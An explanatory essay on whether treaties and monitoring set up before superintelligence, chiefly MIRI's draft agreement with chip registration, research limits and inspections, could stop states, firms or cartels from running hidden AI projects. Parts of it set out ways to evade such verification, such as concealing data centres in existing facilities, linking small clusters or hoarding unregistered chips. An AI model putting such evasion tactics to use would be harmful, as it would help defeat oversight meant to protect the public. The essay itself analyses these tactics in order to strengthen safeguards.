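# Can safeguards set up before AI surpasses people prevent secret AI projects?

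## What counts as a secret AI project, and what preventing one would take

A secret AI project is AI development that its builders hide from the authorities or treaty partners entitled to know about it. Such projects could undermine any plan to slow or halt the development of superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms the best human experts at nearly every task. Under such a plan, each party holds back on the understanding that the others will too. If one party can continue in secret, the others' restraint may only let it take the lead.

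There are two detailed plans of this sort. The first is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, in which Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in Berkeley, draft a treaty for a halt led by the United States and China. The second is the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario in which the two governments delay superintelligence by about ten years, to 2040. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the plan is to do this by slowing research, forcing AI companies to be more open and spreading power across more companies and countries.

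A halt in only some countries would gain little time. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months, and that if both countries stopped without enforcing the halt elsewhere, the next developer would reach the frontier in perhaps a couple of years. Anthropic, an American AI company, argues in *2028* (2026) that it is essential for the United States and its allies to stay ahead of the Chinese Communist Party, because AI may soon be powerful enough to alter the balance of power among nations. A government that thinks this way is unlikely to stop just because its rivals promise to. Even the suspicion of a secret project could end an agreement, since leaders would have to weigh the danger that a hidden rival succeeds against the danger of abandoning the agreement and building superintelligence themselves.

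A safeguard is any rule, monitoring system or agreement meant to prevent, reveal or stop forbidden AI development. It may involve verification (checking that a party keeps to the rules) or enforcement (responding to a breach). Much of the technical literature deals only with verification. For instance, Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) excludes enforcement.

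### Who might hide a project

A state may deceive its treaty partners. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, describes such a state as highly competent at security, possibly with secret data centres, and perhaps running a project that inspectors do not suspect exists. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) counts a verification method as internationally effective only if it works against states determined to conceal a breach.

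A company may deceive its own government. Its position is nearly the reverse of a state's, because the authorities know that it exists and probably know where many of its chips are, but may not know what it does with them. Scher expects such firms to be very good at AI development and generally law-abiding. MIRI's *Summary* of the work by Scher and Thiergart similarly notes that domestic companies tend to be less adversarial than foreign states and less willing to break laws. If the government knows about the work and helps to hide it, this is deception by a state, with the company as its contractor.

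A country that never signed an agreement has no obligation to declare its AI project, so the project is secret only in the sense that the country hides it from a coalition that would try to stop it. It may also pursue the project openly. Scher and colleagues accept that methods for finding hidden projects do not prevent open defiance. For that they turn to export controls on chips and chip-making equipment, then sanctions and, as a last resort, disrupting the work. The small groups outside any agreement that Scher has in mind are rogue academics and poorly funded researchers with ideological motives, who would probably advance slowly or through some wholly new approach to AI, if they advanced at all.

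### Compute, algorithms and data

AI progress depends on algorithms, data, and compute, which is the computing power used to train and run AI systems. Training is the long computation that produces a model by adjusting up to trillions of numerical values, called weights. Running the finished model to answer questions or do work is called inference. Most chips that can run a model can also train one, so if an owner promises to use chips only for inference, someone has to check that the promise is kept.

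Most proposals begin with compute because it is the hardest input to hide. Anyone can copy algorithms and data, but the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* points out that chips are physical and countable, and that one company, TSMC in Taiwan, makes about 90% of the most advanced ones.

Analysts measure the size of a training run in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation. Because chips differ in speed, they measure computing capacity in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip, or about $10^{15}$ FLOP per second. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in early 2025, took roughly $4 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP to train. A thousand H100-equivalents working at half their rated speed perform $5 \times 10^{17}$ FLOP per second, so they would need about $8 \times 10^{6}$ seconds, or three months, to train it.

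The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues sets its limits in these units. It would ban training runs above $10^{24}$ FLOP, require approval and monitoring for runs between $10^{22}$ and $10^{24}$, and forbid anyone to keep more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside a monitored facility. A cluster of exactly 16, running at half its peak speed, would need about four years to reach the banned size. The rules would therefore make the forbidden run very slow for a small cluster, though not impossible, as long as nobody links many such clusters together. One development that worries the people who design these rules is distributed training, which means training one model on chips spread over many sites.

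Under such a regime, a declared data centre is one whose owner has reported its existence and its chips to the verifying party. Chip-use verification means checking what those chips are doing, which their location alone doesn't show. Inspectors might require logs of the work, rerun a sample of it on hardware that both sides trust, or look for the patterns of power draw and network traffic typical of large training runs.

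Secret projects become harder to prevent as algorithms improve, because developers need less compute to reach a given capability. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the required compute falls by a factor of three each year. On that trend, a capability that takes $10^{24}$ FLOP today would take about $4 \times 10^{22}$ in three years. They therefore want to restrict certain AI research as well as chips, a proposal they concede is controversial and "normally a bad idea". Restrictions on research are also harder to verify than restrictions on chips, because testing a new training method may take only a handful of chips and the ideas themselves produce no heat to detect.

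### Four different aims

"Preventing" a secret AI project can mean any of four things, and a safeguard can do well at one and badly at another.

The most demanding aim is to make a secret project impossible, which would require removing the means to build advanced AI at all. Scher and colleagues suggest that if the world decommissioned its AI chips and the supply chain behind them, a country that wanted to break out might need a decade or more to rebuild the infrastructure. They chose not to propose this because it would also destroy the benefits of existing AI. But as long as large numbers of chips remain in the world, secret projects can't be made impossible.

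Detection reveals a secret project without making it impossible. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) divides this task into three parts for nuclear material, and its scheme carries over quite well to AI. In countries with comprehensive agreements, the IAEA seeks to detect the diversion of declared material, undeclared production at declared sites, and undeclared material or activities anywhere in the state. The AI counterparts are chips that go missing from a declared data centre, forbidden training inside one, and a data centre that nobody declared. Being able to detect one of these does little to show that we could detect the others, since even cameras in every known data centre would not find a hidden one.

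A third aim is to keep a secret project slow. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a summary of an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a covert project on smuggled chips could not keep pace with the transparent ones. Legal prohibition might also slow the work by scaring off staff and investors. Scher's informal guess, which he calls speculative, is that prohibition would cut total effort on frontier AI research to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level. Slowness is more reassuring if open, monitored projects continue to advance, because the hidden project then falls further behind. Under a complete halt, a hidden project that makes any progress will eventually pass the visible frontier.

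Deterring someone from starting a secret project requires detection, but detection alone is not enough. In *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, the strategist Fred Charles Ikle (1960) argued that the risk of discovery will not deter a violator unless he fears that the consequences will outweigh his gains. A year later he wrote in *Foreign Affairs* that "detecting violations is not enough" (reprinted in The Foreign Service Journal, 2009). In a booklet from the early 1980s, the IAEA conceded that this was also true of its own work, and added that states are very reluctant to say in advance what penalties they would impose. Superintelligence makes deterrence harder. Scher and colleagues think that whoever built one and kept it under control might gain unrivalled economic, military and technological power. Someone who expects to hold that power before anyone reacts has little to fear from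 sanctions afterwards.

### The timely-detection test

Discovery is useful only if it comes early enough for others to act. Nuclear inspectors worked this idea out decades ago. The model agreement for inspections under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which the IAEA's board drew up in 1970, gives the objective as "the timely detection of diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material". Both adjectives in that phrase needed numbers. A significant quantity is roughly the amount from which someone might make one nuclear explosive, and the IAEA puts it at 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. To decide what "timely" means, the agency estimated conversion time, the time a state would need to turn material into the metal parts of a bomb:

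| Starting material | Conversion time |
|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal | 7–10 days |
| Pure compounds of these, and unirradiated mixtures or scrap | 1–3 weeks |
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium in irradiated fuel | 1–3 months |
| Natural or low-enriched uranium, thorium | 3–12 months |

The agency then set its detection target at the same order of magnitude, which it took to mean within a factor of three. But a full count of the plutonium in a processing plant could take more than ten days and required the operator to stop production, so the IAEA settled for a goal of two to three weeks for the most dangerous materials and relied on seals, cameras and partial counts between full ones. Whether the system has worked as intended is disputed. Roberts, in *Can IAEA Safeguards Work If Nuclear Power Grows*, sees little evidence that it has stopped a diversion in time.

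For AI the equivalent of conversion time is breakout time, which is how long a secret project would need to reach a dangerous capability. Detection time is how long others would need to discover the project. (The IAEA's glossary uses the same term for the time available to inspectors, so in nuclear texts it is a budget and not a result.) Response time has to go in as well. The IAEA can report a breach but has no means of physically preventing one, and whatever other governments do next takes further weeks or months. A safeguard works, then, if

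$$T_{\text{detection}} + T_{\text{response}} < T_{\text{breakout}}.$$

In an invented example, a hidden project needs 24 months, foreign intelligence services find it after 15, and governments spend another 12 confirming the evidence, arguing about it and acting. The safeguard fails by three months, even though the project was found nine months before it would finish. The safeguard would have worked if governments had responded in six months, or if some measure had slowed the project by four months. Slowing a project therefore gives governments more time to detect it and respond.

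Breakout time and detection time both start at the first forbidden step, and response time starts at discovery. A state that sets chips aside before an agreement comes into force does part of the work before there is any breach to detect. Scher and colleagues think large secret state-run AI facilities probably do not exist yet, but they expect this could change as governments realize what is at stake.

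The nuclear comparison is weakest on how much material or computing power a project needs. A bomb takes about as much plutonium now as it did in 1970, but nobody knows how large a training run would produce a dangerous AI system, and better algorithms reduce that size every year. A monitoring system that passes the test when it starts may therefore fail it later, even if nobody cheats on the number of chips. This makes estimates of breakout time for AI much rougher than any in the table above, and the test can only give a probability.

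### When AI is "more capable than people"

There is no single date when AI surpasses people, and so no single deadline for safeguards. Systems pass people in some fields long before others, and they can be better than most practitioners of a skill while still worse than the best. A chess computer beat the reigning world champion in 1997, for example, but this had no bearing on arms control. The standard labels also mark different points. Scher and colleagues use "artificial general intelligence" for systems at human level across all cognitive domains, and expect it to arrive before superintelligence.

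The most important threshold for secret projects is AI that can do AI research itself. Scher and colleagues want their halt to take effect before anyone builds such a system. The expert forecasts they cite for its arrival have medians between 2028 and 2033. They worry about a feedback loop in which AI systems design better AI systems and reach substantially superhuman performance within months or a few years. This would shorten breakout time, but governments would still take as long to deliberate.

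Crossing this threshold would also change what monitors have to look for. A frontier project currently needs people with rare skills. Scher puts the number of researchers relevant to frontier development at thousands or tens of thousands worldwide, few enough for intelligence services to notice who has stopped publishing, and any one of them might talk. Copies of an AI that does research would not need to be recruited, and a foreign government could not encourage them to talk by offering their families asylum. Running a model could become as dangerous as training one, so monitors would also have to watch inference, which would mean covering far more of the world's ordinary computing. One advantage for monitors, according to Scher, is that close surveillance of AI systems raises fewer legal and moral objections than close surveillance of scientists.

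The change will probably be gradual. Scher notes that AI companies are already trying to automate the work of their own engineers and researchers, that people remain important in it, and that AI systems may be doing a substantial share of the research, perhaps all of it, by the time any agreement takes effect. How far this would help a hidden project depends on how much compute AI research needs, which researchers have not settled. Many ideas that succeed in small experiments fail in large ones, and finding out which ones takes a lot of chips. If that is the main constraint, an automated laboratory with few chips would still be slow, because it could not test most of its many ideas at scale. If clever researchers can largely work around the shortage, a small hidden stock of chips becomes much more dangerous once the researchers are AI systems that can be copied.

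## The view that early monitoring can prevent secret projects

The most detailed case that governments could prevent secret AI projects comes from MIRI's Technical Governance Team, which wrote the draft treaty introduced above. The team argues that governments could track AI chips, because training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips that only a few companies can make. Governments could count new chips as they leave the factory, trace most of those already sold, and monitor how the chips are used. Anyone who still wanted to build superintelligence in secret would have only the chips they had hidden and the experts they could recruit unnoticed.

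The supply chain for AI chips is narrow. Scher and colleagues note that Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips, that probably only two or three plants can run the TSMC manufacturing process behind most of them, and that a single Dutch company, ASML, makes the lithography machines that print the finest circuits. Two or three firms dominate the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips also need. A country would find it hard to copy all of this in secret. The main exception is China, which already makes some notable AI chips through its own supply chain and is one of the two countries the treaty most needs to bind.

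The argument also depends on starting early, before AI systems can take over AI research and while there are fewer chips to find. MIRI's earlier research agenda, *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, therefore recommends that governments first build an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional means to stop AI development, and use it later.

It is not clear that there is still enough time. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*, published in November 2025, assumes that the treaty takes effect one to two years later. That same month, MIRI judged that AI systems were not yet good enough to drive research progress. By June 2026, Scher expected them to be doing a substantial share of the research when an agreement came into force. If he is right, the treaty would take effect after verification had become much harder.

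### Limits on training and chips

The treaty has fifteen articles. Article I obliges each party not to develop superintelligence and to stop anyone else within its borders from doing so. Article II presumes that unauthorised development beyond the treaty's limits is aimed at superintelligence, so nobody has to prove what a violator intended. Article III sets up a technical body to run the monitoring and an Executive Council to govern it. At first the Council consists only of the United States and China, and it acts by consensus. The head of the technical body can change a limit at once in an emergency, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the Council approves it.

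Article IV caps training at $10^{24}$ FLOP and requires monitoring of training runs from $10^{22}$ FLOP up to that cap. Before starting a monitored run, a developer must disclose the code, the data and an estimate of the compute. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must then approve the run in writing. The treaty separately caps further training of existing models at $10^{23}$ FLOP. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above the main cap and had published the weights of many of them. Nobody can take back the published weights, but governments might still prevent large modifications to those models.

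Inspectors would also check that each monitored run uses only techniques from an approved list. The list would begin with all the major methods known when the treaty took effect, so an unfamiliar method would be evidence of forbidden research. MIRI expects this to hinder covert projects that have few chips of their own. Their researchers might develop a new method on a small hidden cluster, but to test it at scale they would need a large monitored one, where the new code would reveal the project to inspectors. The list would have no effect on a project with enough hidden chips to do everything in secret.

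The caps are guesses, and MIRI calls its choice a gamble. It bets that $10^{24}$ FLOP is too little with the methods that exist when the treaty begins, and that $10^{22}$ is too little even with methods people develop illegally afterwards. The first bet gets riskier the longer the treaty is delayed. At the threefold yearly improvement mentioned earlier, after one or two years a training run at the cap would achieve what now takes $3 \times 10^{24}$ to $9 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP, a range that includes DeepSeek-R1. MIRI suspects that recent progress has been faster.

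MIRI responds to the uncertainty by setting the cap well below today's frontier. This does not address the concern of a commenter on MIRI's post, who thinks $10^{20}$ FLOP might be enough for superintelligence. A single H100 could perform that many operations in little more than a day, and no government could enforce a limit that low.

Article V requires each government to find every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents, a quantity that cost about $500,000 in 2025. Large data centres could stay where they are, under watch, while the owners of small clusters might have to move their chips into a bigger facility and use them remotely. Governments would update their registers every 90 days, give 14 days' notice before any chips moved, and count broken chips as working ones until inspectors had certified their destruction. The article allows 120 days for the first register. An appendix by Scher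 and colleagues sets out a slower timetable, which begins with the largest sites:

| Cluster size (H100-equivalents) | Deadline for registration | Time the cluster needs to reach $10^{24}$ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Day 1 | 3 hours |
| 10,000 | Day 1 | 28 hours |
| 1,000 | Day 10 | 12 days |
| 100 | Day 100 | 117 days |
| 16 | Year 2 | 2 years |

The times in the last column assume a low-precision number format in which an H100 works about twice as fast as its nominal $10^{15}$ FLOP per second, so the smallest cluster needs two years instead of four. For all but the largest clusters, the deadlines roughly satisfy the timely-detection test. If a cluster of 1,000 chips began a forbidden run on the day the treaty took effect, it would finish on the twelfth day, and the authorities would have until the tenth to find it.

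Monitors might well fail to find a secret project in time. Scher and colleagues think that intelligence services can probably find sites with 10,000 chips, are unsure about sites with 1,000, and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100. MIRI concedes that clusters of 16 chips probably can't be monitored reliably, and hopes that somebody would notice a training run that lasted two years. Linking many small clusters would shorten the run. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) discusses this possibility. Unregistered chips are a bigger worry. MIRI guesses that between 10,000 and 500,000 H100-equivalents would escape registration, and even 10,000 in one place could reach the cap on training compute in just over a day.

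The team is most confident about new chips, the subject of Article VI, and expects monitors to track effectively all of them. Inspectors might install cameras in the factories and count components, including defective ones, at each stage of production. Any factory the inspectors could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. Parties could buy chips from one another fairly freely, but a sale of chip-making equipment would need the Council's consent, because a country might otherwise join the treaty, build up its own chip industry and then leave. The Council could also limit how many chips the world makes each year, so that nobody stockpiles them for a later breakout.

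Article VII covers how the registered chips are used. Methods for verifying chip use are still immature, so the article includes a crude fallback. If inspectors cannot get enough assurance about a group of chips, the owner must switch them off.

### Restrictions on research

Much AI research could continue even if chips were perfectly controlled. MIRI cites early evidence that developers produced about two-thirds of recent algorithmic innovations with less computing capacity than 16 H100s, and so below the treaty's limit. Article VIII therefore restricts research that would make general-purpose AI substantially more capable or cheaper to train. It also covers distributed training, the design of better AI chips and advances in manufacturing them. The technical body would ban some of this work and allow the rest under monitoring. Specialised applications, such as medical diagnosis or drug discovery,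 would remain legal.

Nobody has worked out exactly where these lines would fall. MIRI admitted in November 2025 that it had no good, specific definition of restricted research, and Scher left the question out of his June 2026 study of how to verify the restrictions. This gap is serious because inspectors can't look for a breach until they know what counts as one. The definition also affects how hard their job is. If the treaty banned all new training, they would only have to distinguish training from inference, but Scher thinks most realistic definitions would be harder to enforce by watching what chips do.

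Article IX describes how governments might check on the researchers. Each country would have an agency that stays in touch with people whose work is close to forbidden research and punishes anyone who does that research. American and Chinese officials could interview former AI researchers, keep track of where they work, and place auditors inside high-risk organisations. In MIRI's example, OpenAI becomes a company that only builds products around existing models, and a few embedded auditors make sure that it does nothing more. The American nuclear regulator already keeps two resident inspectors at every commercial nuclear power plant.

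Scher and colleagues think this is manageable because so few people are critical to frontier AI development. They estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, and report a common belief that only a few hundred of them are critical to this work. They cite David Luan, the head of Amazon's AGI research lab, who said in 2025 that he would trust fewer than 150 people with a giant compute budget to develop a frontier model.

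MIRI guesses that if the top 500 researchers stopped work, frontier algorithms would improve at perhaps 33% of the present rate, though it calls this an uncertain gut estimate. Even at that rate, the compute needed for a given capability would fall by a factor of about 1.44 each year, instead of today's 3, and by a factor of nearly 40 over a decade. A capability that required $10^{24}$ FLOP when the treaty began would then require about $2.6 \times 10^{22}$, close to the bottom of the monitored band. A halt of that length would have to restrain far more than 500 people, including newcomers whom a secret project had trained.

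Scher lists 28 ways to verify or support restrictions on research. He expects whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work to be most effective at exposing covert projects. MIRI recommends whistleblower protections as an easy first step because they require no new technology. Scher considers secret data centres the hardest problem and is uncertain how easily countries could verify research restrictions overall.

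### Inspection and enforcement

Under Article X, countries would pool what their intelligence services learn and offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families. If credible evidence pointed to a particular site, the Council could order a challenge inspection, and the host country would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours. Each country might face up to 20 such inspections a year.

The draft treaty's voting rule is a weakness because the Council must agree unanimously to an inspection. The United States and China both sit on the Council, so either could block a search of its own territory. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, states have no right to refuse a short-notice inspection, though Scher points out that no state has yet demanded one. The draft treaty partly compensates by giving the United States and China everything the technical body learns and leaving each free to reach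 its own conclusions.

Once a country raises a suspicion under Article XI, the accused government has 36 hours to acknowledge it and five days to explain. If the Council finds a breach, it can demand closer monitoring or the surrender of hardware, or call for sanctions. Article XII then permits "Protective Actions". Except in emergencies, governments should first try trade sanctions, restrictions on assets, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. If these fail, they may sabotage the project through cyberattacks, seize its chips or bomb its data centres, and the other parties promise not to retaliate.

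Scher and colleagues cite as precedents Stuxnet, a cyberweapon reportedly built by the United States and Israel that destroyed many of Iran's uranium centrifuges in 2010, and the two countries' air strikes on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. They add that these precedents show governments can take such measures, not that the measures will succeed.

The last three articles are about keeping the treaty in force. Article XIII lets the technical body test newly trained models to see whether the limits need to change, and Article XIV provides for amendments and a review every three years. Under Article XV, a country may leave with 12 months' notice, but it must first give up or disable its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment, and it can still be attacked if it then pursues superintelligence. North Korea shows the danger of withdrawal, since it left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and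 carried on with its weapons programme despite sanctions.

One reader asked MIRI how these measures would stop a Latin American drug cartel, which would have plenty of money and might get hold of chips that nobody could legally use any more. MIRI replied that there would be no glut of unusable chips, because owners could keep running existing models on monitored ones. It added that governments would crack down on smuggling, and that few people have the necessary expertise, most of whom would be under strong social pressure not to defect. This seems a good answer about a cartel, but it is less reassuring about a large state, which may be able to make its own chips and can order its own experts to work in secret.

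### Is political will the main obstacle?

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for their treaty does not yet exist, but MIRI maintains that, at least for now, verification is "more blocked on political will rather than physical impossibility". MIRI assumes that world leaders could come to share at least a fraction of its team's belief that superintelligence, if anyone built it soon, would probably kill everybody. Leaders who believed this would let foreign inspectors into their data centres and spend billions on better verification. They would also threaten to destroy the AI infrastructure of any country that refused to cooperate, a situation MIRI calls "verification at gunpoint". The team therefore focuses on whether verification would work if governments tried it.

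Much of this is plausible, because governments could use existing technology to register large data centres, protect whistleblowers, send inspectors into chip factories and switch off chips that they can't monitor. The obstacles are the expense and the risk of leaking secrets, which leaders would accept if they were frightened enough.

Other parts of the plan need time as well as political will. Scher and colleagues think it would take two to five years to develop chip-monitoring hardware that could withstand a capable state's attempts to defeat it. Scher notes that nobody can currently establish an upper limit on an AI system's abilities, which makes it hard to certify that a model can't do AI research. Frightened governments would fund a longer search for hidden chips, and more people might be willing to report them, but a room with a hundred chips would still be hard to find.

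Even if leaders who don't share the team's belief sign the treaty, they might cheat. For example, a government might sign to slow a rival down because it thinks superintelligence would be dangerous in the rival's hands but that its own scientists could control it. Such a government would resist intrusive inspections, and if it sat on the Council it could veto them. Scher and colleagues expect whistleblowers to come forward because any world that adopted the treaty would be widely worried about AI, but people who believed they were defending their country would have less reason to report its violations. Deterrence would also be weaker, because a threat to bomb a great power's data centres is credible only if the attacker fears superintelligence more than war.

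Scher and colleagues don't think everyone has to be convinced. They want military action available as a last resort because some actors will wrongly see superintelligence as a prize, and they believe a worried coalition led by the United States and China could suppress AI development elsewhere. The coalition may well be able to do this in a small state, but that doesn't help if the US or Chinese government is itself unconvinced, because the treaty relies on those two governments to enforce it and each could answer an attack with nuclear weapons.

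Leaders would also have to stay convinced for years or decades, while growing less sure how far a hidden project might have got. MIRI discusses letting the international authorities run a closely supervised "shadow" project, with only as many chips as they think a cheat might have, to find out what is possible. It takes no firm position on the idea. Governments would know more about the threat, but the shadow project might produce an AI system that nobody could control.

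A late change of mind may not be enough either, because some leaders will want proof of the danger before they act, and the most persuasive proof might be an AI system that can already do AI research. To reduce this risk, Scher and colleagues suggest preparations that require much less conviction. Governments could start mapping where the chips are, fund work on monitoring hardware, set up hotlines between American and Chinese officials, and avoid building covert data centres. The two countries could then notify each other of large training runs and test verification methods together before agreeing to any limits. These steps would not stop a secret project, but they would shorten the delay between a decision to halt and a system able to enforce it.

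## The view that secret projects cannot be prevented

The science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, argued that if machines more intelligent than people were possible, somebody would build them even if every government understood the threat and was "in deadly fear of it". Advances in automation bring such large economic, military and even artistic advantages, he wrote, that forbidding them "merely assures that someone else will get them first". MIRI, by contrast, expects frightened governments to make verification work.

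This point is about motives and doesn't explain how the "someone else" would get away with it. A country's rivals can carry on openly if it alone bans the work. But if nearly every country bans it and admits inspectors, anyone who carries on must either hide or be strong enough to survive discovery. Later writers tried to show that hiding would be easy.

### Early arguments about verification

In *Arms control and intelligence explosions*, Carl Shulman (2009) reported that various believers in a coming singularity had rejected calls for regulation because they expected competition between jurisdictions to defeat any rules. Some also cited failures to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. Shulman set out to identify how AI differs from the nuclear case.

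John McGinnis, a law professor at Northwestern University, thought AI would be much harder to control than nuclear weapons. His paper *Accelerating AI* (2010) replied to Bill Joy, a former chief technologist of Sun Microsystems who wanted humanity to give up technologies that could lead to human-level AI. McGinnis argued that if the United States did so alone, rogue nations would have more reason to build it, so a ban would have to be global and somebody would have to verify it. He thought that international institutions could not verify even a ban on nuclear weapons, which require substantial infrastructure and can be built in relatively few ways. There are many routes to AI, and research on it "can be done in a garage". He called verification of a global ban "a nonstarter", and doubted that a government could enforce a ban even on its own residents, "at least at current levels of technology".

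Joy had suggested that scientists take an oath not to do dangerous AI research. McGinnis expected many scientists to refuse, and many governments to stop their scientists from keeping it. Even willing scientists would struggle to keep it, because nobody can predict which discoveries will eventually lead to advanced AI.

Shulman and Armstrong (2011) agreed that AI research needs only skilled people and computing hardware, so inspectors would have to watch scientists and computers throughout the territory of every member state. They also argued that sanctions could come too late. Governments can punish a breach of a nuclear agreement after the fact, but a secret AI project might start an intelligence explosion, their name for the feedback loop described earlier. The first five nuclear powers tested their first bombs over nineteen years, from 1945 to 1964. In an intelligence explosion, a lead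 of a few months could put one country many generations of technology ahead, perhaps far enough to disarm its nuclear-armed rivals safely.

Shulman and Armstrong left open the possibility of agreement. They argued that states have more to gain from cooperating over AI than over nuclear weapons, because an intelligence explosion anywhere would endanger every state, whereas nuclear deterrence has been stable enough that one more nuclear power is not an overwhelming threat. They also suggested that early AI systems might give some powers a decisive advantage, which those powers could use to enforce safety rules. That advantage would help little if the safeguards have to work before such systems exist.

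*Responses to Catastrophic AGI Risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2013) surveyed the debate. One pessimist it discusses, the economist James Miller, thought an AI race might trigger a nuclear war. He thought every country had an interest in avoiding such a war, but that secret development would be so easy that most would break a treaty anyway. Sotala and Yampolskiy were less sure, noting that cutting-edge research usually requires large investments, which even modest surveillance might detect. They supported regulation in general but rejected proposals to give up AI altogether, because there was no precedent for permanently giving up such a general-purpose technology.

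### What large data centres changed

McGinnis and Vinge both judged hardware by comparing it with the human brain. Sotala and Yampolskiy cite estimates of the brain's capacity from $10^{14}$ to $10^{17}$ operations per second. Very roughly, this is the capacity of between a tenth of an H100 chip and a hundred H100s, and a college might afford that many. But these estimates are of the computing needed to run a mind, and training one has turned out to take far more. A hundred H100s working at half speed would need about two and a half years to train DeepSeek-R1.

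The need for large data centres therefore undermines McGinnis's claim that AI requires little visible equipment. Sotala and Yampolskiy's survey already included a counter-argument from the writer Gwern Branwen, who had pointed out that progress in computing depends on a few expensive chip factories, which governments could easily regulate and nobody could build in secret. MIRI's plan to count chips is also based on this dependence on a few factories.

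McGinnis was closer to the truth about research. As MIRI concedes, most recent algorithmic innovations needed too few chips for its limits to block them. Someone in a garage might still invent a better training method, but would have to test it at scale elsewhere. MIRI also ran into the problem McGinnis raised, that discoveries are hard to predict, when it tried to define the research its treaty would forbid.

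Vinge's argument did not depend on the equipment being small. He expected superhuman AI only after computers had become substantially more powerful than brains, because developing the software would involve many false starts. The cost of a data centre may exclude poorer competitors, but the richest still have as much reason to compete. Shulman and Armstrong's point about late sanctions also applies to projects of any size.

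### The argument today

People who now argue that secret projects cannot be prevented usually accept that such a project needs a lot of chips, but they argue that a determined state could hide enough of them for long enough to finish the project.

People who hold this view first argue that the incentive to cheat grows when others abstain. In an open race, a small hidden project would probably finish far behind the leading companies, and its results would be worth little. If everyone else stops, the same project has no competitors, and success might bring a monopoly on superintelligence. MIRI acknowledges that if only some countries join its agreement, the most responsible will slow down while the reckless race ahead.

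A simple calculation shows when cheating would seem worthwhile. Let $p$ be the chance that a secret project succeeds before others stop it, and $C$ the cost of punishment if it fails. Let $V$ be the value to the cheat of a superintelligence that it controls, $D$ the damage it suffers if it loses control, and $q$ its own estimate of the chance of losing control. Cheating then seems worthwhile if

$$p\,[(1-q)V - qD] > (1-p)\,C.$$

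When everyone else halts, $p$ rises because no rival can finish first, and $V$ probably rises too. Suppose, for illustration, that $V$ is 100, $D$ is 1,000, $C$ is 20 and $p$ is 0.3. A government that puts the risk of losing control at 1% would expect to gain from cheating, while one that puts it at 5% would expect to lose slightly. A treaty might therefore fail because one government is slightly more confident in its scientists than the others are in theirs. Shulman and Armstrong similarly thought the most optimistic or cavalier powers were more likely to take the lead in a race.

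The same calculation partly supports MIRI. If better monitoring reduced $p$ to 0.1, cheating would not be worthwhile even for a government that saw no risk. So governments would not all have to share MIRI's fears, as long as each thought a secret project would probably fail.

Discovering a secret project could also break up the agreement, because countries with their own chips might join the race if they doubted that sabotage would stop the project. Companies might add to the pressure. Firms outside the agreement would avoid the cost of complying and could undercut firms inside it, giving those firms a reason to lobby their governments against joining.

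States also have better places to hide a data centre than companies do. A government could put one inside a factory or military base that already uses a great deal of electricity, so that neither the building nor its power supply would look new. The government would still need chips that are not on the register and staff who keep the secret, so this approach is most useful to a country that makes its own chips or sets some aside before registration starts.

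Better algorithms would also let a hidden project do more with the same chips, so any fixed limit on training compute eventually becomes too high. Officials could lower the limit, but each reduction would bring more computers under the rules, including clusters too small to monitor reliably.

But chips wear out, and MIRI expects this to shrink the hidden stock over time. If algorithms improve threefold each year, the rate given earlier, two-thirds of the hidden chips would have to fail every year to stop the project from becoming more capable. If restrictions on research slowed the yearly improvement to a factor of 1.44, about 31% would have to fail. MIRI knows of no good estimate of the actual failure rate.

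AI systems that can do research would also make secrecy easier, because a project would need fewer people, leaving fewer who might talk. MIRI accepts that many plans would work less well if such systems became widely available. It also says nobody knows when AI will pass a point of no return.

### Countries outside the agreement and criminal groups

A country that refuses to sign an agreement could build superintelligence itself. It could also host forbidden work for a member state that wants to avoid inspections, or attract researchers whose work has become illegal at home. Few people can advance frontier AI, so MIRI thinks that even a handful of these researchers would greatly strengthen a project outside the agreement. Center on Long-Term Risk's *International Cooperation vs. AI Arms Race* considers the possibility that private developers would flee to a "safe haven" country to avoid a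 government takeover, but suggests that the international community might prevent this.

MIRI's main answer is that outsiders could do little without chips. If the coalition included the United States, China and their close allies, MIRI thinks it would be virtually impossible for any other country to make state-of-the-art AI hardware. Members would also check that outsiders were not using the coalition's data centres remotely. Countries that joined would get access to supervised computing and help paying for monitoring. Those that stayed out would face import bans on their AI services and, if they pursued superintelligence, the Protective Actions described earlier. Researchers who went abroad to do forbidden work would risk arrest. The coalition would also pay for former AI developers to move into safer research, which would make them more expensive for a rogue state to hire.

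This is a good answer for most countries, because they have few advanced chips and depend on trade with the United States or China. It is much weaker if a country with a large stock of chips stays out of the coalition, and MIRI calls it vital that such countries join. Outsiders could also improve their algorithms until the coalition's advantage in chips no longer mattered, though MIRI thinks a state with little compute would need many years to do this.

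Sanctions and trade incentives have less influence on criminal groups. The reader who asked MIRI about a Latin American drug cartel argued that cartels are already interested in unusual weapons and that governments have found no lasting way to defeat them. If everyone else stopped developing superintelligence, some cartels would see it as a chance to gain a decisive advantage. The reader expected surprisingly many AI researchers to defect to the cartels in a "prohibition world", and thought the only alternative was to recognise cartels as something like states, hoping they would sign the agreement.

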